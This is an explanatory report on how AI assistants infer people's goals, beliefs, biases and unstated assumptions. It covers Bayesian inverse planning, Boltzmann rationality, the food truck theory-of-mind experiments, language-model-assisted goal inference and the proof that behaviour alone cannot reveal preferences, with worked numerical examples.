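# How AI collaborators infer human intentions, biases and unstated assumptions

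## What an AI collaborator has to infer about a person

An AI collaborator is a system that works with a person on a shared task, such as an office assistant that drafts documents or a robot that helps assemble furniture. To help, it has to estimate the person's goals and beliefs about the situation. It can't observe these directly, so it infers them from the person's words and actions, along with assumptions about people in general that come from its designers or training data. Psychologists and computer scientists have worked on versions of this problem since the 1970s, and their methods differ mainly in what they assume about the person.

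### What a request leaves out

Suppose a sales manager types to an office assistant, "Write up the quarter's sales for Thursday." The request includes a subject and a deadline, but not what the manager intends to bring about with the write-up. In formal models, this intention is called the goal. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, similarly describe how somebody who asks for a summary of a report may need a different kind of document for a meeting than for catching up on a project they have just joined.

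The manager also has beliefs about the world, some of which may be false. They may think the spreadsheet in the shared folder is final when the finance team corrected it yesterday. They may also have biases, which are systematic tendencies to judge or choose in ways that depart from the evidence or from their own aims. A manager who gives too much weight to the latest month will want a gloomy report after one bad March. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious example, in which a physician fixes on an early diagnosis of asthma and discounts later signs of heart failure.

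Some of what the manager leaves out seems too obvious to mention, such as that the report will be in English, that it will follow the company's financial year, and that nobody outside the company will see it. A hidden prior is a belief or assumption that a person brings to joint work without stating it. Hidden priors can be false, like the manager's belief about the spreadsheet, which the manager has no reason to mention.

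*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, draws similar distinctions. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from. Someone who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so the model should point out other bugs it notices. That user probably also wants the fix in the programming language they are already using, but might not mention this even when describing their final goals. The constitution calls such unstated standards "background desiderata", which are close to what this report calls hidden priors.

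An assistant can learn only part of this by asking the user, so some inference is unavoidable. Molinaro and colleagues cite research in which people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important, including in strategic decisions at organisations. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) considers an assistant that organises a busy week for its user. The assistant stops being useful if it asks for confirmation too often, but it may cancel an important meeting if it acts too freely. It also has to tell lasting preferences from temporary constraints, which a calendar does not label.

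### Two meanings of "prior"

The word "prior" has two meanings in this subject. In statistics, a prior is the probability an observer gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. An assistant that expects most managers to want short reports has a prior in this sense. A hidden prior is a person's unspoken assumption, such as a manager's assumption that the report will be in English. Problems arise when the assistant's prior about people does not match the hidden priors of the person it is helping.

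A language model's prior comes from training and isn't written down anywhere, but it affects what the model does when its instructions don't cover something. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured it indirectly in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, and checked how often three models met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, the outputs satisfied an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The rate was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

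These models were from 2024 and early 2025. The strongest guessed more unstated requirements than the weakest, so current models probably guess still more. The difference between kinds of requirement is likely to last longer than the totals, because a convention that nearly all users share is easier to learn from training data than a need that arises from one person's circumstances. Yang and colleagues also found that defaults change between model versions. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it. For a user who relied on that default, the assistant's assumptions would have changed even though the user had done nothing differently.

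### From goals to actions and back

Formal methods describe the person with a reward function, a policy and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to how much the person values each state or action. The policy specifies what the person does in each situation, and the planner turns the reward function into the policy. The planner uses the person's beliefs about what each action leads to, so even a perfectly rational planner produces a mistaken action if one of those beliefs is false.

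A planner can also be biased. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) represents biases as changes to the planning calculation. Reducing the weight on future rewards makes the simulated person short-sighted, while changing the person's expectations about an action's results can make them optimistic or give them an illusion of control.

An observer sees fragments of the policy and has to work backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, do this with Bayes' rule:

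P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the observer's prior. P(action | goal), the likelihood, is the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get the posterior, the observer multiplies the two terms for each candidate goal and scales the results so that they sum to 1.

The likelihood needs a model of how people choose. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that a person usually picks better options but errs at random:

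P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of each action depends on the goal, and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every option is equally likely, and as β grows the person approaches perfect choice. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a justification for this formula. The Boltzmann distribution assumes only that the person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best option. A wider margin corresponds to a lower β.

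### One click under different assumptions

Suppose the manager begins the write-up by opening a short report template instead of a long one. The assistant considers two possible goals, a short report and a long one. The template that matches the manager's goal is worth 1 to the manager, the other is worth 0, and β is 2. A manager who wants a short report then opens the short template with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. A manager who wants a long report opens it by mistake with probability of about 0.12.

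If the assistant starts with an even prior, the posterior for "short report" is 0.88. But if past work suggests this manager wants a short report only one time in five, the two products are 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.176 and 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.096, and the posterior falls to 0.65.

The manager may also have a false belief about the templates. If there is a 30% chance that the manager has the two mixed up, the likelihood of the click is 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or 0.65, for somebody who wants a short report, and 0.35 for somebody who wants a long one. With an even prior, the posterior for "short report" falls from 0.88 to 0.65.

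| What the assistant assumes | Probability that the manager wants a short report |
|---|---|
| Even prior, no confusion, β = 2 | 0.88 |
| Prior of 0.2 for a short report | 0.65 |
| Even prior, 30% chance of confusion | 0.65 |
| Prior of 0.2 and 30% chance of confusion | 0.32 |
| Even prior, manager clicks at random (β = 0) | 0.50 |
| Even prior, only the short template on the menu | 0.50 |

When the assistant accounts for both the low prior and the possible confusion, it reverses its conclusion and infers that the manager probably wants a long report. It also raises its estimate of the chance that the manager has confused the templates from 30% to 53%. The click depends on both the manager's goal and the manager's beliefs, so a mistake becomes more likely when the goal that the click suggests is less plausible.

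The last row of the table covers the options the assistant thinks the manager had. Jeon and colleagues stress that a choice is informative only relative to its alternatives, and that an observer who has to guess the alternatives may guess wrong. If the long template wasn't on the menu, the manager's click is not evidence of a preference against it.

An assistant also cannot tell from a click which assumption is right. If it rules out confusion but assumes the manager is careless, with a β of about 0.63, it arrives at 0.65 too. The difference matters in practice because a confused manager needs to be told which template is which, while a careless one only needs a way to undo the click.

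More clicks do not necessarily help. Under the first set of assumptions, each click on the short template multiplies the odds that the manager wants a short report by about 7.4, so after five clicks they are roughly 22,000 to 1. If the manager has been confusing the templates all along, the assistant is almost certain of the wrong goal. An assistant that allows for a 30% chance of lasting confusion never puts the probability of a short report above 0.70, however many clicks it sees.

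The main objection to Boltzmann rationality, raised by Horter and colleagues, is that a fixed β treats human error as random noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgements in a consistent direction. They study reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They use a second language model to estimate whether each choice reflects a bias, and lower β for the suspect ones. The trained model then favoured biased answers less often. Lowering β gives a choice less weight as evidence, but cannot reverse what the choice is evidence for. If the manager has probably confused the templates, a click on the short template is evidence that the manager wants a long report, and no β of zero or above can produce that inference.

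Simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fit this analysis. Estimating β before inferring the reward function helped somewhat when the simulated people were biased, but a tuned β could not always capture the bias. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) conclude, more harshly, that if the model cannot explain a person's behaviour when the reward function is known, nobody can use it to recover the correct reward function from behaviour alone. Boltzmann rationality is still the default because it is simple and any replacement has to specify which errors people make.

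### Where the methods come from

Learning from demonstration trains a system on examples of a person doing the task. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, designers record which action the person took in each situation and use ordinary supervised learning to produce a policy that imitates those choices. This requires no reward function or theory of the person, and it can work well in situations like the recorded ones, but it tends to fail in others. ALVINN, a neural network that Dean Pomerleau trained in the 1980s to drive a van, learned from people who kept to the road, so its examples did not show how to recover after drifting towards the edge. A small error takes such a system into a situation that its teacher never entered, where further errors are more likely. Designers can ask the teacher for the right action in the situations that the system reaches. They can also try to infer the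 aim behind the demonstrations, because an aim such as staying on the road still applies when the van is near the edge.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes this second route. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, reversed the problem by starting from optimal behaviour and finding the reward function. They worked with Markov decision processes, a standard model of acting step by step in which each action changes the state of the world. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way around this for imitation. Their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the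 expert's own reward function, even if it never identifies that function. This is enough for an apprentice repeating the expert's task, but a collaborator doing a different part of the job needs to know the aim itself.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) deals with the ambiguity in a model of drivers' routes. It describes each route through a road network by features such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. Among all the probability distributions over routes that reproduce the drivers' average features, it chooses the one that implies no further preference. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the Boltzmann formula applied to whole routes.

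They tested the method on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The model was given the start and end of a new trip and predicted the route. Its predictions shared 79% of the distance with the real routes, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. Drivers evidently care about more than time, and the method inferred some of what they care about without asking them. A later form, maximum causal entropy IRL, had become the most popular version by 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

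These methods assume a planner and solve for the reward function, because behaviour alone does not determine both, as a later proof showed. They also treat the person as someone to observe. In a related model called an assistance game, the person and the assistant work together to maximise a reward function that only the person knows at the start, so the person can teach the assistant and answer its questions.

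The psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who were studying chimpanzees, introduced the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because it yields predictions of behaviour. Psychologists disagree about how the ability works. *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) describes two of the main positions. According to theory-theory, people form and test hypotheses about minds, much as scientists do. According to simulation theory, they ask what they would do in the other person's place. Cuzzolin recommends that a machine start with simulation when it has no evidence about a person. However, the machine may choose quite differently from the person it is simulating, and will then misread them in a consistent direction.

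Baker and colleagues modelled theory of mind as inverse planning, which infers a person's goals and beliefs by calculating which ones would have led a planner to act as the person did. They begin with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and started the next. Each explanation corresponds to a different prior over goals. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot, described to them as an alien, move through a maze towards one of three marked places, and rated how likely each destination was. Their ratings best matched a model in which goals usually persist but occasionally change. This model predicted the ratings better than a simple rule based only on the latest step, which suggests that people weigh the whole path.

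The maze experiments leave out one of the manager's hidden properties, a false belief. Baker and colleagues assumed that the alien sees the entire maze, so its beliefs always match its surroundings. An observer that makes this assumption can't represent a false belief, so it would mistake the manager who mixed up the templates for someone who is careless or wants a short report.

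## The food truck experiments on how people infer beliefs and desires

People can often tell from someone's movements that they have made a mistake. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday morning and finds the door locked. An observer would probably say that Harold wants a book and wrongly thinks the library is open. But if he arrives after hours with a book due the next day, he may know the library is closed and be heading for the night drop box. Baker and his colleagues call such inferences "ill-posed" because many combinations of beliefs and desires fit the same behaviour. Their food truck experiments test how people choose among these combinations, using characters who, unlike the alien in the maze, can be wrong about their surroundings.

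### One walk to lunch

A student leaves an office to look for lunch. Three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is missing on any day. From the office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. The observer watches an animation of the scene from above and can see that the Lebanese truck is behind the building and that the Mexican truck has not come. The animation shades whatever the student cannot see at each step.

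The student first walks past the Korean truck. Someone who liked Korean food best would have stopped there, so the student probably wants one of the other trucks and thinks it might be behind the building. At the corner, the student sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, pauses, and goes back to the Korean truck. The student therefore prefers Korean food to Lebanese and can't have made the walk for the Lebanese truck. The remaining explanation is that the student hoped to find the Mexican truck, which never appears on the screen.

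Observers drew the same conclusion. They rated the student as liking Mexican food most and Lebanese food least, and judged that the student had probably expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. A simpler rule, such as assuming that the student's goal is wherever the student ends up, would pick the Korean truck.

The walk is also evidence of how strong the belief and the desire were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step costs the student 1 point, that the student likes Lebanese food least, and that looking round the corner adds 10 steps to lunch whichever truck the student then eats at. For a perfect planner, the detour is worth taking if

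P(Mexican truck is there) × (value of Mexican food − value of Korean food) > 10

The table shows the expected gain from looking, after subtracting the 10 points, for two strengths of preference and three strengths of belief.

| | 10% sure the truck is there | 50% sure | 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican worth 40 points more than Korean | −6 | +10 | +26 |
| Mexican worth 15 points more than Korean | −8.5 | −2.5 | +3.5 |

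The student would look in only three of the six cases. If an observer starts by treating all six as equally likely, the walk rules out the 10% belief and raises the probability of the strong preference from one half to two thirds. If the observer then learns that the student thought there was only an even chance that the Mexican truck was there, the preference must be strong. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) call this joint inference in their fuller account of the experiments, *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, because the observer's conclusions about the student's beliefs and desires affect each other.

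### Working backwards from a planner with limited information

The researchers model the student as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of acting step by step when part of the situation is hidden. The student starts with probabilities that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing, and updates them by Bayes' rule based on what is in the line of sight. At each step, the student weighs the value of eating at each truck against the effort of walking there. The student usually takes the better action but sometimes errs at random, an assumption called Boltzmann rationality.

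The observer reverses this process. For a single action, Baker and colleagues apply Bayes' rule as follows:

P(beliefs, desires, view, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated beliefs, desires) × P(updated beliefs | view, initial beliefs) × P(view | situation) × P(initial beliefs, desires, situation)

P(initial beliefs, desires, situation) is the observer's prior. P(view | situation) is the probability that a student sees a particular thing from a particular place, and at the corner it is close to 1 for seeing the Lebanese truck. Under P(updated beliefs | view, initial beliefs), the probability the student assigns to the Mexican truck being there then falls to almost zero. P(action | updated beliefs, desires) is high for turning back only if the student prefers Korean food to Lebanese.

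The observer repeats this calculation along the whole path for every combination of initial beliefs and desires. Only a preference for the Mexican truck explains both the detour and the return, so it gets a high posterior without any special rule about absent trucks.

### How closely the model matched people

Sixteen people from an MIT subject pool watched 78 scenarios, which varied the buildings, the starting point, the path and the number of trucks present. After each one, they rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly the student had believed, before setting out, in each possibility for the far spot. In 2011, Baker and colleagues reported correlations between the model and the average ratings of 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, using the 54 scenarios that showed a complete path. In the 2017 paper, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.78 across 73 scenarios. Both papers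 have the same participants and design, so the later figures seem to come from a fuller analysis of the same experiment, not a replication.

The 2017 paper adds a second experiment with 176 people recruited online. Participants could not see the food carts and had to work out where they were from the student's path. The student preferred cart A to cart B and cart B to cart C, and either A or B might be closed. In one scenario, the student sees what is in the north spot, walks on until the west spot comes into view, and goes back to the north one. Most participants concluded that B was in the north and A in the west. If the student had not yet found A, they would have gone on to check the east spot, so they must have found A closed and settled for B.

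Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The figures are correlations with people's average ratings.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations (second experiment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

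In a version of the model where the student always knows where the trucks are, walking round the building and back makes no sense, and that version could not predict the belief ratings at all. In a version where walking takes no effort, a long detour is no longer a sign that the student strongly wanted or expected something. The motion-cue model leaves out mental states and predicts ratings of desire and belief directly from movements towards a spot, using weights that the researchers fitted to the data.

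In the first experiment, the motion-cue model predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone do not show that people reason about minds. Baker and colleagues reply that the cue model's predictions mostly fell into two clusters, with little variation within each, and that it did worst of all on desires. The second experiment is better evidence, because the cue model did much worse than the full model there even though the researchers fitted 48 weights to the motion cues.

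The figure for desires is less impressive than it looks, because it mainly shows that the model can distinguish seven types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, and once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no relation to those ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). Belief ratings did change with small differences in the layout, and the model captured some of that change.

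These correlations compare the model with human observers. A cartoon student has no real favourite truck, so the experiments cannot show whether the observers, or the model, would be right about an actual person. An assistant has to be right about the person it is helping, and to test that, researchers need tasks in which they know the person's goal and can check the system's guess against it.

### Assistants that combine instructions with actions

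In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) designed tasks of this kind for an assistant that also receives instructions. The meaning of an instruction can depend on what the speaker is doing. For example, someone who asks "Can you hold that door?" relies on the listener to notice which door the speaker is walking towards.

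Their method, CLIPS, models the person as planning for both partners at once. For each possible goal it computes a joint plan, which sets out what the person will do and what the person expects the assistant to do. The person follows their own part of the plan and may mention a few of its main steps aloud. A language model estimates how likely the person's words are as a way of expressing those steps. In simplified form, the assistant then calculates

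P(goal, plan | words, actions) ∝ P(goal, plan) × P(words | plan) × P(person's actions | plan)

The assistant's own actions are deliberately left out of the evidence. If an assistant that had been standing still treated its inaction as part of the person's plan, it would infer that the person has a goal they need no help with.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS in two simulated worlds. In one, a player collects keys, opens coloured doors and tries to reach one of four gems. In the other, two partners do household tasks such as laying a table. The instructions were often ambiguous or incomplete. When a player asked for a red key and there were three, CLIPS chose the one that fitted the player's route. When a player asked for one red key but needed two, CLIPS picked up both. The table shows the average probability that each version assigned to the person's true goal.

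| Evidence used | Gem puzzles | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and actions (CLIPS) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The comparable figure for 100 people who judged the gem puzzles was 0.67. The assistant can help before it is sure of the goal, because it chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals still plausible. In one puzzle, a player asked it to unlock a red door when there were two, and it chose the door that led to both gems the player might have wanted.

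Combining the two kinds of evidence clearly helped, but the researchers wrote the problems themselves and measured helpfulness with a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. The results therefore don't show how well the assistant would cope with someone who plans differently.

### Language models as likelihoods

In CLIPS, the language model scores only the person's words. A conventional planner works out how likely each action is under each goal, so someone has to specify the goals, the actions and their costs in advance. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) gives the language model a larger role. The model proposes hypotheses about what a person wants and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. The system then applies Bayes' rule by ordinary arithmetic.

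The researchers tested this on a version of the food truck walk in which someone heads for a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and goes back to a Chinese one. Of the 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes, the one that fits the walk best is Japanese first, then Chinese, then Mexican. GPT-4o gave it a probability of 48.4% with the Bayesian method, but only 1.2% when simply asked for the probabilities. Two other prompting methods made the model more confident that the person liked Chinese food best, which is the mistake of inferring the goal from where the walk ends.

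The same method did less well at false beliefs in a larger test of 300 scenarios about people looking for things in an apartment. It raised GPT-4's overall accuracy in identifying goals from 34.0% to 67.5%. When the person in the scenario had a false belief, though, accuracy rose only from 42.7% to 46.6%, and humans scored 76.7%.

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a model of the person, rather than to supply likelihoods. The language model turns a description of the scene into code that specifies what the person might want, what they can see and what each action does. A separate program then does the inverse planning. On the original food truck scenarios, the results correlated with people's ratings at 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for OpenAI's o3 answering directly.

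When the same small language model wrote the code but answered the questions itself, the correlations fell to 0.03 and 0.19, so most of the benefit came from the explicit calculation. All of these language models are now old. In 2025, o3 already did about as well as the full method on several of the gem puzzles, and current models may do as well on the food trucks too.

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, tested language-model likelihoods with real people. A person and a robot arm built a small structure from nine coloured pieces, working from opposite sides. Each had a picture of the target structure from their own side and could not see the other's picture. A standard Boltzmann model would have to solve a separate planning problem for each picture the person might have. The robot instead used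 a language model to predict what the person would do under each candidate picture, and then to score how well those predictions matched what the person had done. It used these scores as the likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

The robot started with a probability of 0.25 for each of four candidate pictures, and its average probability for the correct one rose at both updates. Teams took an average of 5.2 steps with this robot and 6.4 with a version that had the same planner and could also hold a conversation, but did not estimate the person's picture. Average trust scores afterwards were 84.9 and 81.1, respectively. These differences are encouraging, but the study had only five participants, all graduate students, so they could easily be due to chance.

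The third robot in the study used a policy that had learned by practising with another trained policy. Four of the five participants gave up on it in frustration. In simulation, two of these trained policies working together finished the task every time, in an average of five steps, but a trained policy paired with a language-model partner never finished. The training had apparently prepared the policy for partners that behave as it does, and people behave differently.

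### What the person thinks the assistant knows

People can also hold false beliefs about the assistant. The sales manager might assume the assistant has seen the finance team's corrections when it has not. To notice this, the assistant needs second-order theory of mind, the ability to reason about what someone believes about another's beliefs.

In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) studied this with a card-sorting task in which people taught a rule to a computer learner. The rule might be that red cards go in bin 1, blue cards in bin 2 and green cards in either. The teacher placed one card at a time, the learner replied with a statement about the rule, and the teacher ended the session when they thought the learner knew it. The researchers expected teachers to keep placing red and blue cards, which illustrate the rule well but may not let the learner rule out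 a different one, such as a rule about shapes.

The learner with second-order theory of mind kept several models of the teacher, including some with this tendency. It used them to estimate what the teacher thought the learner knew, then compared that estimate with what it actually knew. If the gap was large enough, it told the teacher. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to learn a rule about shape, but that the cards' shading was still a possible explanation.

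Thirty people each taught the second-order learner and two others that did not model the teacher's beliefs. The other two also sometimes gave two statements, to keep the amount of feedback similar. After two-statement feedback, people chose more informative cards for the second-order learner than for either of the others. They also rated its feedback as more useful (3.62 on average, against 3.14 for each of the others). But they did not finish faster or feel more confident that it understood them, and many wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they could not tell them apart. Callaghan and colleagues think the task may have been too easy to show larger differences.

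Second-order reasoning can also guide how a robot moves. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes how a robot can make its goal easy for an onlooker to recognise. The robot converts its planning problem into the version the onlooker would have in mind, and estimates which goal the onlooker would infer from each possible plan. If the two versions differ too much, the robot may have to explain itself in words.

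### Short lists of goals

Most of these systems choose from a short list of goals, such as three trucks, four gems or four pictures of a structure. The posterior probabilities must sum to 1 over the list, so a missing goal always gets a probability of zero, and the system assigns high probability to whichever listed goal looks most similar. Neither the CLIPS tests nor the construction study gave anyone a goal outside the list, so neither measured how often this would happen.

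In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that inverse planning relies on hand-written specifications of how the world works and how people choose, which rarely hold outside controlled settings. They instead train a neural network to infer beliefs and desires from the routes of simulated pedestrians. The network can treat a change of habit as a sign of a belief. For example, someone who stops going to a place they usually visit may think it has closed.

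This removes some of the manual work, but like the hand-specified approach, the network still has a fixed list of 24 destinations and assumes that people take nearly the shortest route. Unlike that approach, it also needs labels that state what each pedestrian believes and wants, which researchers can produce for a simulation but not for real people.

Defenders of inverse planning have proposed ways to lengthen the list of possible goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) treats this list as potentially infinite. The observer generates candidates from what it has seen and uses Bayesian inference to filter them. In Gelpí and colleagues' method, a language model supplies the candidates, though they warn that it may propose stereotyped ones. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) addresses the complaint about manual work. It proposes that theory of mind is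 like a small, fixed programming language that an observer uses to write a new model for each situation. These proposals make it more likely that the true goal is on the list, but do not guarantee it.

### Computing cost

The 2011 model allowed seven possible values for each truck, which makes 7³ = 343 reward functions for three trucks and would make 117,649 for six. The researchers had to solve a planning problem for each reward function. Exact planning in a POMDP is intractable in general even for one reward function, and second-order theory of mind nests one such model inside another. Callaghan and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using the nested model only to track beliefs, without computing optimal plans from it.

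Baker and colleagues answer that their theory concerns what people infer and leaves open how they compute it. An observer could guess the student's desires first, use them to infer the beliefs, and then revise the desires, without considering every combination. They also point out that approximate planners can handle problems with millions of states. CLIPS reduces computation by planning only around the current situation. *Who Knows What* (2026), which reviews recent work on the problem, describes a newer method that uses a planner's likelihoods as a training signal, so that a model learns to infer mental states in a single pass. This moves most of the computation from each conversation to training, and makes it harder to see which assumptions produced an answer.

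### The assumption of near-rational planning

In five of the 78 food truck scenarios, the student took a long route when a shorter one would have served any purpose better. No combination of beliefs and desires in the model could explain these walks. These five scenarios accounted for most of the largest errors in the 2011 analysis, and the 2017 analysis left them out. The 2017 correlations therefore cover only walks that a sensible planner might take.

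Baker and colleagues have two replies. First, walking towards food is an old and familiar problem, which people may well solve efficiently, whereas the well-known demonstrations of human irrationality involve less familiar kinds of choice. Second, the model describes observers, who may expect others to act rationally even in situations where people do not. This would explain why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising.

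Both replies are reasonable for a theory of how people understand each other, but the second creates a problem for anyone building an assistant. If people see more rationality in each other than there is, an assistant that matches their judgements will make the same mistake. It would look for a belief or desire behind every detour, including those the person took out of habit or carelessness.

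## The proof that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an assistant cannot learn from behaviour alone how rational people are, however much behaviour it observes. It therefore has to assume something about their rationality, such as that they plan almost rationally. The result extends an older, milder problem that arises even when the person is perfectly rational.

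### Ambiguity about a rational person

Some of the older ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward leaves a rational person's preferences in the same order. For a Boltzmann-rational person, doubling the rewards has the same effect as doubling β, so an observer cannot tell whether the person has strong preferences or chooses carefully.

Potential shaping causes more trouble, because it moves value from one step of a plan to another. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a formula for it, which in this report's notation is

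R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ × E[Φ(s′)]

Here s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. The next state may be uncertain, so E averages over the possibilities. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. Over a whole plan, the potentials cancel except for that of the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does. The person therefore behaves identically under R and R′.

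Suppose someone at home can eat a salad or walk to a bakery for cake, and γ is 0.9. The table shows one possible reward function and a shaped version of it, in which the bakery's potential is −10 and every other state's is 0.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Eat salad at home | 5 | 5 |
| Walk to the bakery | −1 | 8 |
| Eat cake at the bakery | 10 | 0 |
| Leave the bakery without cake | 0 | −10 |
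| Walk and cake together, seen from home | 8 | 8 |

A rational person walks to the bakery and eats the cake under both reward functions. But under the original, they put up with the walk to get the cake, while under the shaped version, they love the walk and get nothing from the cake.

A change in the environment can show which reward function the person has. If the bakery closes and the person knows it, someone with the original reward function stays at home, because the walk now costs 1 point and leads to nothing. Someone with the shaped version still goes, because the walk itself is worth 8 points and the salad only 5. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of methods from economics and machine learning, cites a 2021 proof that behaviour in two environments can be enough to determine the reward function up to a constant, if actions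 have sufficiently different results in the two.

An assistant can rarely arrange such an experiment. Economists often assume that they know the value of one action in each state, called an anchor action. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction in which the researchers assumed that a reader who stops reading gets a reward of 0. In the bakery example, assuming that leaving without cake is worth 0 rules out the shaped version. Kang calls such an assumption a normalisation, because it does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit everything the person has done and still mispredict what they would do in new circumstances. For an assistant, this warning matters more than Kang's point, because people want help in situations that the assistant has not seen before.

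Adversarial IRL, a machine-learning method, tries to learn the reward and the potential separately. In one experiment that Rawat and Rust describe, researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. The robot learned to crawl using the reward function that adversarial IRL had learned, while a robot trained by a method without this separation failed completely. Kang finds that the separation is guaranteed only under strict conditions, including that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that the reward depends on the state, not the action.

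### Three explanations for choosing cake

All of these results assume that the observer knows how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R) of a planner p and a reward function R, and call a pair compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. They also give the observer perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, so a lack of data cannot be the problem. The observer can predict everything the person will do and only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

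Take somebody who always chooses cake over salad. At least three pairs fit.

| Planner | Reward function | Predicted choice | What an assistant would bring to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, picks the best option | Cake 1, salad 0 | Cake | Cake |
| Anti-rational, picks the worst option | Cake 0, salad 1 | Cake | Salad |
| Acts by rote, picks cake whatever the rewards | Cake 0, salad 0 | Cake | Either |

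Watching the person in other cafés does not help, because an anti-rational salad lover would choose cake there too. Changing the environment can reveal differences between rewards related by potential shaping, but these three pairs predict the same behaviour in every environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the example. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. So a person's behaviour alone rules out no reward function.

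The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To calculate how likely a policy is under some reward function, an observer has to average over planners, weighted by how probable each one is:

P(π | R) = sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior over planners, P(p), this likelihood is undefined. The inverse planning models in the previous section avoid this problem by assuming a single, nearly rational planner.

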